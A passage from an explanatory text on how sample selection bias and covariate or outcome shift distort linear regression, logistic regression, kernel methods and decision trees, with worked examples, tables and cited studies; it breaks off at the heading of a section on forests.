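The paper's result for logistic regression is similar and holds even when the population differs from the sample in a direction that has no effect on the outcome. Suppose altitude has no bearing on a disease, and the sample comes from the lowlands while the population lives in the mountains. The fitted coefficient on altitude will be close to zero but not exactly zero, and the mountain altitudes magnify the error. For a shift of length $r$ in such a direction, the trace is about $d + r^2$. The excess still shrinks as $n$ grows, which agrees with Zadrozny's test on census data, where a logistic model trained on a biased sample eventually performed as well as one trained on a random sample.

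### A straight line on a curved relation

All of this depends on the true relation being a straight line. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) state in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that, among populations with the same average outcome at each value of the features, the least-squares coefficients depend on the distribution of the features if and only if that average is a nonlinear function of them. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the idea to other kinds of regression by defining a model as misspecified if its fitted coefficients depend on the distribution of the features.

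A parabola shows how large the effect can be. Let $x$ be uniform on $[0, 1]$ and let $y = x^2$ exactly. Suppose the sample contains only cases with $x \leq h$. Among these cases the covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ is $h^3/12$ and the variance of $x$ is $h^2/12$, so the fitted slope is $h$. The intercept is $-h^2/6$ and the average squared error on the sample is $h^4/180$. With $h = 1$, the sample covers the whole population and the fitted line is the best possible line, $x - 1/6$.

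| Sample covers $x$ up to | Fitted slope | Error on the sample | Error on the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.0018 | 0.0135 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0003 | 0.0420 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00002 | 0.1003 |

When the sample stops at 0.5, the fitted line has half the slope of the line that best fits the population, and its population error is about 120 times its sample error. At $x = 1$ it predicts 0.46, where the true value is 1. When the sample stops at 0.25, the line's population error is greater than 0.089, the error from always predicting the population's average $y$.

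The sample error falls as the sample gets narrower because a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. Buja and colleagues similarly point out that a wrong model is more likely to look right when it is checked over a narrow range of features. Noise makes the curve even harder to see. If $y$ had noise with a variance of 0.01, the bend in the lower half of the parabola would add only about 3% to the residual variance there. With 100 cases, a standard test for curvature at the 5% level would miss it about half the time. Yet the line's population error would be 0.052, five times its error on the sample.

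A fitted line can go wrong even when the sample covers the whole range of $x$. Suppose cases with $x \leq 0.5$ are nine times as likely to be selected as the rest. The fitted slope then converges to 0.81 and the population error to 0.0101, nearly twice the best possible.

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, raise each case's importance weight to a power between 0, which gives ordinary least squares, and 1, which gives full weighting. If the linear model is correct, every power leads to the same coefficients as the sample grows. If it is wrong, the coefficients can change with the power, and only full weighting reliably leads to the best line for the population.

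Two careful studies can therefore use the same features, outcome and model and still find different slopes. Buja and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the disagreement researchers find when they combine studies. With one feature, a reader can compare the ranges the studies covered, but with several, the studies may differ in combinations of features that the average and range of each feature do not show.

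Comparing two estimates of a slope's standard error can sometimes reveal problems with a linear model. The textbook formula assumes a linear relation and constant noise, but the bootstrap, which refits the model on resampled cases, assumes neither. In a regression of homelessness on the characteristics of 505 Los Angeles census tracts, Buja and colleagues found a standard error of 0.32 by the formula and 0.58 by the bootstrap for the share of industrial property. The ratio of the slope to its standard error fell from 2.8 to 1.6, below the usual threshold for significance of about 2. A gap this large suggests that the linear model is misspecified or that the noise varies across tracts. Finding no gap is weaker evidence that the model is right, since a wrong model can also pass such checks.

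### Selection on the outcome flattens the slope

Winship and Mare illustrate selection on the outcome with a study of schooling and income that includes only people who earn less than $15,000. Nearly everyone with little schooling earns less than that, so the sample represents them well. Among people with a lot of schooling, the sample includes only those who earn unusually little for their education. The noise in the sample is therefore negative on average and becomes more negative as schooling rises. This makes the covariance in the slope formula negative, so the estimated effect of schooling is too small.

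For normally distributed data one can calculate the size of this effect. Take $x$ and $y$ in standard units with correlation $\rho$, so that the true slope is $\rho$. The easiest route is to turn the regression round and write size in terms of price:

$$x = \rho y + u$$

Here $u$ is independent of $y$ and has variance $1 - \rho^2$. If selection depends only on $y$, it leaves $u$ unchanged. Let $\theta$ be the variance of $y$ among the selected cases, as a share of its variance in the population. Then

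$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, y \mid S = 1) = \rho\theta \qquad \mathrm{Var}(x \mid S = 1) = \rho^2\theta + 1 - \rho^2 = 1 - \rho^2(1 - \theta)$$

and dividing the covariance by the variance gives the fitted slope:

$$b_S = \rho \times \frac{\theta}{1 - \rho^2(1 - \theta)}$$

When the records contain only houses below the median price, the example population has $\theta = 1 - 2/\pi = 0.363$ and $\rho^2 = 0.5$. The multiplier is $0.363 / 0.682 = 0.533$, so the slope falls from 0.707 to 0.377. The fitted line is $-0.585 + 0.377x$. For a house two standard deviations larger than average, it predicts a price of 0.17, while the true average for such houses is 1.41.

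The table shows the same calculation for other price ceilings.

| Houses in the records | $\theta$ | Fitted slope | Error on the records | Error on the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.707 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheapest 90% | 0.712 | 0.588 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Cheapest 50% | 0.363 | 0.377 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Cheapest 25% | 0.242 | 0.275 | 0.19 | 1.73 |

With the ceiling at the median, about three quarters of the extra population error comes from the line being too low at the average house, and the rest from its slope being too flat. The line still has a lower population risk than the perfectly flexible learner trained on the same records, whose risk is 1.10. But the flexible learner has a slightly lower error on the records, 0.26 against 0.27, so a developer who chose between them by that error would choose the one that does worse on the population.

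Truncation also shrinks the slope more when the relation is weaker. A ceiling at the median price multiplies the slope by 0.75 if the correlation $\rho$ is 0.9, but by 0.39 if it is 0.3. If size determined price completely, $\rho$ and the multiplier would both be 1, and truncation would not change the slope.

The formula holds for any selection rule that depends on price alone, and some rules make the slope too steep. If the records contain only the cheapest quarter and the most expensive quarter of houses, prices vary more in the records than in the population, so $\theta = 1.86$ and the slope is 0.92. Other rules shift prices without changing their variance. For example, the selection probability may fall by the same percentage for every unit increase in price, at least over a limited range. The slope is then correct, but every prediction is too low by the same amount.

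When several features are jointly normal, the same algebra applies, with $\rho^2$ replaced by the share of the outcome's variance that the features explain together. Every slope is multiplied by the same factor, so a developer could still trust the ratio of two slopes, such as the effect of a bedroom relative to that of a bathroom. Winship and Mare credit Goldberger's *Linear regression after selection* (1981) with showing that all the slopes shrink in this case. They add that for other distributions selection may bias an estimated effect in either direction.

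Real selection rules can be far more complicated than a single ceiling. Kouridakis, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features*, describe astronomical surveys in which instrument limits, survey design and the filters of earlier catalogues remove stars in several separate bands of luminosity. The analyst may not know where these bands lie. The paper gives an efficient algorithm that still recovers the true coefficients if the noise is normal and the analyst knows an upper limit on the number of bands.

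### The bias as an omitted variable

Heckman called the bias from selection an "omitted variables" bias, and the regression equation shows why. In the selected sample, the average outcome at a given $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, S = 1] = \alpha + \beta x + \mathbb{E}[e \mid x, S = 1]$$

The last term is the average noise among the selected cases. It acts like an additional feature that a regression of $y$ on $x$ alone omits.

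Calculating this term requires an assumption about how selection works. Suppose a case enters the sample when $w + v > 0$, where $w$ is a score that depends on known characteristics and $v$ is a standard normal variable that stands for everything else. The selection probability is then $\Phi(w)$. If $e$ and $v$ are jointly normal with covariance $c$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[e \mid x, S = 1] = c\,\lambda(w) \qquad \lambda(w) = \frac{\varphi(w)}{\Phi(w)}$$

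The function $\lambda$ is the inverse Mills ratio, which is the normal density at the selection threshold divided by the probability of selection. It is also the average value of $v$ among the selected cases. This average is close to zero when almost everyone is selected, because $v$ can then take almost any value, and it rises as selection becomes less likely, because only cases with a high $v$ get in. The ratio is 0.20 for a selection probability of 90%, 0.80 for 50% and 1.75 for 10%.

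The price ceiling in the example population fits this form. A house enters the records if $0.707x + e < 0$, which is the same as $w + v > 0$ with $w = -x$ and $v = -e/0.707$. The covariance $c$ is −0.707, so among recorded houses

$$y = 0.707\,x - 0.707\,\lambda(-x) + \text{noise}$$

where the remaining noise averages zero at every size. The omitted term is the gap between the perfectly flexible learner's prediction and the true average price. The usual formula for omitted variables says that the fitted slope equals the true slope plus the coefficient of the omitted variable times the slope of that variable on $x$. Among recorded houses $\lambda$ rises by 0.467 per unit of $x$, so the fitted slope is $0.707 - 0.707 \times 0.467 = 0.377$, as before.

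The omitted term vanishes if $c = 0$, that is, if the unrecorded influences on selection are unrelated to the noise in the outcome. This is selection on features, as long as the model includes every characteristic in $w$ that also affects the outcome. The term is negligible if nearly every case is selected. If all cases have the same score $w$, the term is constant and shifts the intercept but not the slopes. More generally, the slope in a model with one feature is unaffected whenever $\lambda$ is uncorrelated with that feature in the sample.

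For the same reason, a variable that has no effect on the outcome can appear to have one. Suppose that having young children makes a woman less likely to take a job but does not change the wage she is offered, and that women with unusually good offers are more likely to work. If 80% of women without young children work and 40% of women with young children do, $\lambda$ is 0.35 for the first group and 0.97 for the second. Suppose also that the noise in log wages has a standard deviation of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.5 with $v$, so that $c = 0.2$. Among working women, those with young children will then earn about 13% more on average, because fewer mothers with ordinary offers work. A regression on working women would wrongly show this difference as an effect of having young children.

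Heckman's two-step correction estimates $\lambda$ for each case and adds it to the regression as a feature. It normally needs some information on the unselected cases, which a truncated sample does not contain. The exact formula for $\lambda$ assumes that $v$ is normal, but the omitted-variable argument does not need this assumption, because the regression leaves out the average noise among selected cases either way.

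### Logistic regression and selection on the label

Logistic regression predicts a label that is either 0 or 1. It assumes that the log odds of the label are a linear function of the features:

$$\log\frac{P(y = 1 \mid x)}{P(y = 0 \mid x)} = \alpha + \beta x$$

Since selection multiplies the odds at each $x$ by the ratio of the two classes' selection probabilities, it adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log odds:

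$$\log\frac{P(y = 1 \mid x, S = 1)}{P(y = 0 \mid x, S = 1)} = \alpha + \beta x + \log\frac{P(S = 1 \mid x, y = 1)}{P(S = 1 \mid x, y = 0)}$$

If selection depends only on the label, the ratio of the selection rates of classes 1 and 0, $r_1/r_0$, is the same for every $x$. The sample then follows a logistic model with the same slopes as the population and an intercept higher by $\log(r_1/r_0)$. The slopes stay the same because logistic regression is linear in the log odds. A model that is linear in the probability would not keep its slopes.

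This is why medical researchers can use case-control studies. If a disease affects one person in a thousand and makes up half the sample, people with the disease were 999 times as likely to be selected as people without it. The intercept is too high by $\log 999 = 6.9$. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, proposed to subtract the excess. The online chapter *Rare Events* gives their correction as

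$$\tilde{\alpha} = \hat{\alpha} - \log\left(\frac{1 - \tau}{\tau} \cdot \frac{\bar{y}}{1 - \bar{y}}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the share of 1s in the population and $\bar{y}$ is their share in the sample. The quantity in brackets is $r_1/r_0$, so the developer needs to know only how common the label is in the population.

Without the correction, the model predicts a risk of 50% for a person whose true risk is 0.1%, and 91% for a person whose true risk is 1%. It still ranks the two correctly, and the second person's odds are still about ten times the first's. But the second person's predicted risk is only 1.8 times the first's, while their true risk is ten times as high. SAS, which makes statistical software, tells its users that this kind of sampling leaves odds ratios intact but makes predicted probabilities, risk ratios and false positive rates wrong.

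If selection depends on both the label and the features, the last term in the log-odds equation can vary with $x$ and so distort the slopes. Suppose age has no effect on an illness. Among young people, the ill are three times as likely as the healthy to visit the clinic that supplies the data. Among old people, they are six times as likely. The odds of illness in the clinic's records are then twice as high for old people as for young ones, and logistic regression gives old age a coefficient of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ instead of 0. Knowing how common the illness is in the population would allow us to correct only the intercept.

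Selection that depends on both the features and the label does not always bias the slopes of a logistic model. If old people visit the clinic twice as often as young people whether or not they are ill, and illness triples the chance of a visit at any age, the factor for age cancels when we compare ill and healthy people of the same age. Only the intercept shifts, by $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. The slopes change when the label's effect on selection varies with the features.

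If the log of the ratio is linear in a numerical feature $x$, its slope is added to $\beta$. If it is curved, the log odds in the sample are curved too, so a logistic model that was correct for the population is misspecified for the sample, and its slopes also depend on the mix of features. The intercept result also fails if the logistic model was already wrong for the population, even when selection depends only on the label. Oversampling people with a disease, for example, changes the mix of features because they differ from people without it, and the slopes of a misspecified model depend on that mix.

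## Kernel methods

Straight lines and logistic curves have a fixed shape, and much of the damage in the previous section came from fitting that shape to the wrong mix of cases. Kernel methods are more flexible. They predict the outcome of a new case from its similarity to the training cases:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, K(x, x_i)$$

The kernel $K$ measures how similar two cases are, $\alpha_i$ is the fitted weight of training case $i$, and $b$ is a constant offset. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $K(x, x') = \exp(-\lVert x - x'\rVert^2/\gamma^2)$. It equals 1 for identical cases, 0.37 for cases one bandwidth $\gamma$ apart, 0.02 at two bandwidths and 0.0001 at three.

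Kernel ridge regression picks the function that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert^2$$

This is ERM with squared error plus a penalty. The norm $\lVert f \rVert$ measures complexity and is larger for functions that bend more sharply, and the developer sets $\lambda$ to control how heavily complexity is penalised. Support vector regression has the same kind of penalty, but its loss is zero for errors below a tolerance and increases linearly above it, so cases within the tolerance get a weight of zero. The soft-margin support vector machine predicts one of two classes from the sign of $f(x)$, and its loss penalises training cases that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it.

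### Predictions far from any training case

With a Gaussian kernel, every similarity score fades to zero as a new case moves away from the training data, and only the offset remains. How fast this happens follows from a property of the ridge solution, in which each weight equals the training error of its case divided by $n\lambda$. If the nearest training case is at a distance $d$, then

$$|f(x) - b| \leq \frac{\text{average absolute training error}}{\lambda}\; e^{-d^2/\gamma^2}$$

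With an average error of 0.56 and $\lambda = 0.001$, the ceiling is about 10 at two bandwidths from the data, which is too high to rule out much. So just outside the data, the curve may continue a trend or swing away from it. The ceiling falls to 0.07 at three bandwidths and is practically zero at four.

Suppose again that the records from the example population leave out every house larger than average, and that the developer uses a bandwidth of 0.5. A house of size 2 is four bandwidths from the nearest record, so the model predicts the offset. Developers usually set the offset to the average training outcome, which is −0.56 here, while the true average for houses of size 2 is 1.41. The model also predicts −0.56 for a house of size 3, and very nearly that for every house above 1.5, about 7% of the population. Averaging the most similar recorded houses would give a better prediction of about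 0. If the developer models prices in dollars and leaves the offset out, the model predicts a price of zero for a house unlike any in the records.

Far from the training data, the predictions of support vector regression with a Gaussian kernel approach the offset $b$. A support vector classifier with the same kernel gives every distant case the same label, determined by the sign of $b$. Linear and polynomial kernels do not shrink towards zero with distance, so models that use them extend the fitted line or curve indefinitely.

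### One penalty for dense and thin regions

The penalty shrinks predictions towards the offset, most strongly where the sample has few similar cases. Suppose a group of cases have identical features and no similarity to any other case. If the group makes up a share $p$ of the sample and the offset is held fixed, kernel ridge regression moves the group's prediction only a fraction $p/(p + \lambda)$ of the way from the offset to the group's average outcome.

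| Group's share of the sample | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.01$ | $\lambda = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

With $\lambda = 0.01$, a group that makes up half of the population but only 1% of the sample gets half of the correction it needs. In a random sample it would get 98%. Some shrinkage is useful because the average of a few noisy outcomes is unreliable, but in a large sample even this group has enough members for a reliable average. A developer who tunes $\lambda$ to minimise error on the selected cases gives the group only 1% of the weight, so a small gain from a smoother fit elsewhere can outweigh the group's errors.

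A single bandwidth can also be too narrow where training cases are sparse. When a method averages the outcomes within a window of width $h$, the squared error from blurring the curve grows roughly as $h^4$, while the squared error from noise is inversely proportional to the number of cases in the window. The best width is then proportional to the density of cases to the power $-1/5$, so a region 32 times as sparse needs a window twice as wide. Kernel ridge regression smooths somewhat more where cases are sparse, but a single bandwidth limits how far it can adapt. If two neighbouring training cases both lie one unit above the offset and the penalty is negligible, the prediction halfway between them is 1.14 when the cases are one bandwidth apart, 0.72 at two bandwidths and 0.21 at three. A bandwidth that suits the crowded middle of a sample can therefore leave dips between the few cases at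 its edge.

Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) point out in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that weighted kernel ridge regression amounts to giving each case its own penalty, $n\lambda$ divided by the case's weight. Under-represented cases have large weights, so their penalty is weaker. For the isolated group above, the correct weights restore the fraction it would have had in a random sample.

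### Soft and hard margins

The soft-margin machine treats thin regions in much the same way, which explains Zadrozny's claim that selection on features affects it but not the hard-margin version. The hard-margin machine minimises $\frac{1}{2}\lVert f \rVert^2$ subject to the condition that every training case lies on the correct side of the boundary, at or beyond the margin. The soft-margin machine instead minimises

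$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert f \rVert^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i$$

where $\xi_i$ is the amount by which case $i$ falls short of the margin, and $C$ is the price of a shortfall. The sum over cases, which the hard-margin problem lacks, lets the density of the sample affect the boundary.

The penalty $C$ is also the largest weight that a single training case can have. Suppose a group of ill people closely resemble one another and nobody else in the data, and healthy people are so numerous that the offset is about −1, the target value for "healthy". With $m$ members of this group in the sample, $f$ can reach at most $-1 + mC$ for them. If $C = 0.01$ and selection has left only 40 of them, this limit is −0.6 and the machine labels them all healthy. With 800, as a random sample might contain, $f$ reaches +1 and the machine labels them ill. A hard-margin machine has no such cap and would classify the group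 correctly from a single member.

Zadrozny's argument for the hard margin assumes that some boundary separates the training classes without error, and that every $x$ has some chance of selection, so that the cases nearest the boundary are eventually sampled. To illustrate this, she drew 500 points from each of two classes and made selection more likely towards one side, and the boundary hardly moved. Real classes usually overlap. A Gaussian kernel can still separate them if no two cases with identical features have different labels, but only by bending the boundary around every mislabelled case.

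For the soft margin, she trained on census data in which people under 30 were nine times as likely to enter the sample as older people. The error fell as the sample grew, but the gap in error between biased and random samples did not close. For some soft-margin machines, more data can close the gap. In the example of the ill group, 20 times the data with the same $C$ would solve the problem, because the sample would contain 800 members of the group. This agrees with Hein's result that the effect of selection on features disappears as the sample grows if the machine is flexible enough.

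### When the kernel can represent the truth

How large the sample must be depends on how rare the rarest cases are. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, measure this by the largest ratio of population density to sample density, $B$. In terms of selection probabilities,

$$\frac{p(x)}{p(x \mid S = 1)} = \frac{P(S = 1)}{P(S = 1 \mid x)} \leq B \quad \text{for every } x$$

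A random sample has $B = 1$. In the town with two districts, $B = 5$ because of the eastern houses. If selection excludes any part of the population, no finite $B$ exists and the theorem does not apply.

They assume that selection depends on features only and that the true relation $f^*$ belongs to the class of functions that the kernel can represent. With high probability, provided $\lambda$ is not too small, unweighted kernel ridge regression then satisfies

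$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{f}(x) - f^*(x))^2\big] \leq 4\lambda B \lVert f^* \rVert^2 + 80\,\sigma^2 B\,\frac{\log n}{n}\sum_{j}\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j + \lambda B}$$

The expectation runs over the population, so the left-hand side is the excess population risk. The noise level is $\sigma^2$, and $\mu_1 \geq \mu_2 \geq \dots$ are the kernel's eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue belongs to one of the building blocks that make up the kernel's functions, and the penalty discourages the use of blocks with small eigenvalues. The sum is roughly the number of blocks whose eigenvalue exceeds $\lambda B$, which is the number of quantities to estimate from the data.

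The first term is the error from the penalty flattening the curve, and it rises with $\lambda$. The second is the error from noise, and it falls as $\lambda$ rises. Selection multiplies both by $B$, because an error can be up to $B$ times as large on the population as on the sample.

For a kernel with only $D$ building blocks, as in linear or polynomial regression, the best guarantee is proportional to $\sigma^2 B D \log n / n$. For smoother families with infinitely many blocks, whose eigenvalues fall as $j^{-2a}$, it is proportional to

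$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2 B \log n}{n}\right)^{\frac{2a}{2a+1}} \quad \text{with} \quad \lambda = B^{-\frac{1}{2a+1}}\left(\frac{\sigma^2 \log n}{n}\right)^{\frac{2a}{2a+1}}$$

In both cases $B$ appears only in the ratio $B/n$, so in the worst case $n$ selected records give about the same accuracy as $n/B$ random ones. With $B = 5$, 10,000 selected records are equivalent to about 2,000 random ones. The best penalty for the infinite family shrinks as $B$ grows. If $a = 1$ and $B = 8$, the error is four times as high as for a random sample and the penalty should be half as large. A smaller penalty makes the fit noisier but flattens it less in regions that the sample under-represents.

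Ma and colleagues also prove that, for every $B$, there are populations and samples on which no method can beat this rate by more than a factor of $\log n$. So unweighted regression is close to the best possible in the worst case, and the developer needs only an upper limit on the ratio, not the selection probabilities. That limit may still be hard to get, and tuning the penalty on the selected cases does not provide it. According to *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift* (2026), Wang's method chooses the penalty on population cases without known outcomes, using predicted outcomes instead, and comes close to the best rate.

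#### Plain ERM over the right class can fail

The result depends on the form of the penalty. A developer could instead run ERM with a hard limit, choosing the function with the lowest training error among those with $\lVert f \rVert \leq 1$. On random samples, both methods attain the best possible rate when the true function satisfies the limit. For selected samples, Ma and colleagues construct cases with $a = 1$ in which the hard limit's error is at least proportional to $B^3/n^2$. If $B$ grows as $n^{2/3}$, this lower bound does not shrink as $n$ grows. The penalised version's error still shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/9}$, so halving it takes about 23 times as much data.

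The limit fails even though the true function satisfies it. ERM picks the function in the class that fits the sample best, which may be far from the one that fits the population best. The penalised method avoids this with a small penalty that allows functions more complex than the true one. In simulations with 8,000 to 128,000 cases, the norm of the fitted function grew steadily with $B$. This failure qualifies the earlier result that maximum likelihood is optimal for well-specified models, which concerned models with a fixed, finite number of parameters.

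#### Unbounded ratios and faster algorithms

A finite $B$ is a strong requirement. If size has variance 1 in the population and 0.9 in the sample, both normal with the same mean, the density ratio grows without limit as houses get very large or very small. But these houses are rare, and the average of the squared ratio over the sample is only 1.006. For such cases, Ma and colleagues analyse a weighted version of the method that caps the largest weights. Its guarantee replaces $B$ with this average square, apart from extra logarithmic factors. In the two districts, the average square is 2.8, against a $B$ of 5. In the normal example, it becomes infinite if the sample variance falls to half the population variance.

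*Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift* (Fan, Guo and Shi, 2025) extends the analysis to a family that includes ridge regression, gradient descent stopped after a set number of steps, and a method that discards every building block with an eigenvalue below a threshold. The unweighted versions attain the best rate if the density ratio is bounded, but may fall short if it is unbounded. Versions with capped weights come arbitrarily close to the best rate. The robustness to selection is therefore not specific to the ridge penalty.

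Kernel methods are slow on large samples, because the standard solution takes time proportional to $n^3$ for $n$ training cases. Della Vecchia, De Vito and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression*, build predictions from a random subset of $m$ training cases while still fitting to all of them. In a common setting, an $m$ of the order of $\sqrt{n}\log n$ is enough to match the learning rate of the full weighted method. On 25,000 phone-sensor records, a subset of 1,550 cut training from 56 minutes to 10 seconds with no loss of accuracy. If the model is well-specified, the unweighted subset method learns at the same rate in $n$, but its bound depends more heavily on the largest density ratio, $B$. With $B = 100$ in the common setting, it is 10 times the bound for the weighted version.

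### When the kernel cannot represent the truth

All of this assumes that the kernel can represent the true relation. If it cannot, the best possible result is the function in the class closest to the truth, called the projection. "Closest" means the smallest squared distance averaged over some mix of cases, so the projection depends on the mix. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that unweighted kernel ridge regression converges to the projection for the sample's mix. Their bound on the distance between the fitted function and the population's projection has one term that shrinks as $n$ grows and another, the distance between the two projections, that does not.

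Models with additive kernels fit a separate curve for each feature and add the curves, so they cannot represent interactions. Suppose a house carries a premium of 1 if it is both large and central, and 0 otherwise. If the four combinations of size and location are equally common in the town, the best additive model for the town predicts a premium of 0.75 for large central houses. Suppose, however, that large central houses make up 1% of the training records and the other three combinations 33% each. With unlimited data, the fitted premium for large central houses is then 0.08. The average squared error is 0.009 on the training records and 0.21 in the town, where the best additive model has an error of 0.0625.

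The same thing can happen with linear and polynomial kernels, and with approximations that use a fixed number of random features. It does not happen with a Gaussian kernel in the limit of unlimited data, because the kernel's functions can come arbitrarily close to any reasonable curve, so both projections coincide with the truth. But coming close to a curve with a jump requires functions with a very large norm, which the penalty discourages at any realistic sample size.

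Gogolashvili and colleagues simulated regression with a Gaussian kernel, training on cases centred at 0 and testing on cases centred at 1.5. Unweighted regression with its best penalty did slightly better than the weighted version when the true curve was smooth, but weighting helped when the curve was almost a step. The unweighted method also did clearly worse on the benchmark data of Della Vecchia and colleagues and in *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* (2025). So a Gaussian kernel does not guarantee that a developer can ignore selection on features.

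### Selection on the outcome

A richer kernel can remove the bias from selection on features because the sample and the population share the same true relation, but selection on the outcome makes the two relations differ. Gogolashvili (2022), in *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift*, proves that when selection depends on $y$ alone, kernel ridge regression with the wrong weights, or with none, converges to the projection of a function that differs from the population relation. Without weights, that function is the average outcome among the selected cases at each $x$. A richer kernel approximates this average more accurately but gets no closer to the population relation.

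Suppose a house in the example population is a third as likely to enter the records if its price is above the median as if it is below. Every house can enter, and the density ratio for size is bounded, so the sample would look harmless to someone who checked only the features. But among houses of average size, the recorded average price is −0.28, while the true average is 0. Among houses of size 2, the recorded average is 1.34 and the true average is 1.41. As the number of records grows, a Gaussian kernel fit converges to the recorded average at both sizes.

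Correct weights, three times as large for the expensive houses as for the cheap ones, would remove the bias. The error would still fall at the usual rate as the sample grows, and the size of the largest weight would affect only the amount of data needed. In classification, only the ratio between the weights of the two classes has to be right. But weighting cannot correct for the missing houses if the records contain none above the median.

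Gogolashvili simulated both kinds of selection with a cubic relation, 200 training cases and polynomial kernels of degree 2 and 3. When only the mix of features differed, the degree-3 kernel, which can represent a cubic, did about as well without weights as with them. When the distribution of outcomes differed, the unweighted method had a much higher error with either kernel.

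## Decision trees, random forests and boosting

A regression tree, like a kernel method, predicts from similar training cases. A kernel method measures similarity with a formula that the developer fixes in advance, whereas a tree uses the training outcomes to determine which cases count as similar. The algorithm starts with all the cases in one group, called a node. It splits them using the yes-or-no question about a single feature, such as whether the floor area exceeds 120 square metres, that gives the lowest squared error when each side predicts its own average outcome. It then splits each side in the same way, and stops when the groups are small or another split would reduce the error too little. The final groups are called leaves, and the prediction for a new case is the average training outcome in its leaf.

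The gain from a split has a simple form. If one side holds a share $q$ of the node's cases, and the two sides have average outcomes $m_1$ and $m_2$, the split lowers the average squared error in the node by

$$q(1 - q)(m_1 - m_2)^2$$

A good split therefore separates high outcomes from low ones and does not leave one side nearly empty. Classification trees work the same way, but replace the squared error with a measure of how mixed the classes are.

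A single tree changes a lot when a few training cases change, so developers usually combine many. In a random forest, as *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) describes it, each tree is grown on $n$ cases drawn with replacement from the $n$ training cases, with some randomness in which features it may split on, and the forest averages the trees' predictions. Boosting adds trees together. Each new tree fits the errors left by the sum of the earlier ones, which stay as they are, and according to *Imputation procedures in surveys using nonparametric and machine learning methods* (2020) developers usually shrink each tree's contribution. With $B$ or $M$ trees $T$ and a shrinkage factor $\nu$, the two predictions are

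$$f_{\text{forest}}(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} T_b(x) \qquad f_{\text{boosting}}(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \nu\, T_m(x)$$

### Selection on features changes the splits

Zadrozny argued that selection on features affects decision trees because of how splits are chosen. Each candidate split uses one feature, so the outcomes on either side of it depend on the mix of the other features, which selection changes.

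Suppose half of a town's houses are central and half are new, and location and age are unrelated. A central location adds 300 thousand to the price and a new building adds 200 thousand. In the training records, half the houses are new but only 5% are central. In units of 100 thousand, the gain from splitting on location is $0.05 \times 0.95 \times 3^2 = 0.43$, and the gain from splitting on age is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 2^2 = 1$. A tree limited to one split therefore splits on age. In a random sample the gain from location would have been 2.25, and the tree would have split on location instead.

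| Single split on | Average loss in the records | Average loss in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Age | 0.43 | 4.07 |

Ignoring location accounts for only 2.25 of the loss of 4.07. The rest comes from the leaf averages. Only 5% of the new houses in the records are central, compared with half of the new houses in the town, so the prediction for new houses is too low by $0.45 \times 300 = 135$ thousand. The same is true of old houses.

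Zadrozny's suggestion that a tree's leaf estimates stay correct even if its splits are biased therefore does not hold for the one-split tree. If the developer allows a second level of splits, the tree ends up with four leaves, each containing one kind of house, and all four averages are correct whichever question came first. Under selection on features, the error in a leaf's average with unlimited data is

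$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mu(x),\, P(S = 1 \mid x)\ \big|\ \text{leaf}\big)}{P(S = 1 \mid \text{leaf})}$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the true average outcome at $x$. The leaf average is correct if either the true average or the selection probability is constant within the leaf. This held in the test that decision trees passed for Fan and colleagues, because the feature that controlled selection had no bearing on the class. But they also note that a tree can only approximate a sloping boundary with steps. Within each step the true average varies, and the leaf averages depend on the mix.

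### Thin regions get wide leaves

Selection also affects how finely a tree divides each part of the feature space. Take a leaf of width $h$ in one feature, in a region where the density of training cases is $d$ and the true curve rises with slope $\beta$. Cutting the leaf in half separates two groups whose averages differ by $\beta h/2$. The gain within the leaf is $\beta^2 h^2/16$, and the leaf's share of the sample is $dh$, so the training error falls by

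$$\frac{d\,\beta^2 h^3}{16}$$

If a tree always makes the split with the largest gain and stops at a set number of leaves, the gains from further splits end up roughly equal across leaves. Leaf width is then proportional to $d^{-1/3}$, where $d$ is the local density of training cases, so a region eight times as sparse gets leaves twice as wide. If the tree instead keeps splitting until it reaches a minimum number of cases per leaf, the leaves in the sparse region are eight times as wide.

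In the example population, with 10,000 records of houses below the median price and a minimum of 20 records per leaf, the last leaf must start at a size of about 1.70 or lower. All houses above that size, 4.5% of the population, get the same prediction, although their true average prices differ a great deal. In a random sample, the last leaf could start at 2.88 and cover 0.2% of the population.

The truncation in this example also affects which splits the tree chooses. The true average price rises by 1.41 between a house of average size and one of size 2, but the average recorded price rises by only 0.30. Because the gain depends on the square of the difference, a split between such houses gains about a twentieth of what it should for the same number of cases. The tree therefore uses most of its splits on small houses. However it divides the large ones, each leaf averages only the cheap houses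 in it. The leaf for houses above 1.70 predicts about −0.27, while their true average price is 1.49.

### No forest can predict above the highest training outcome

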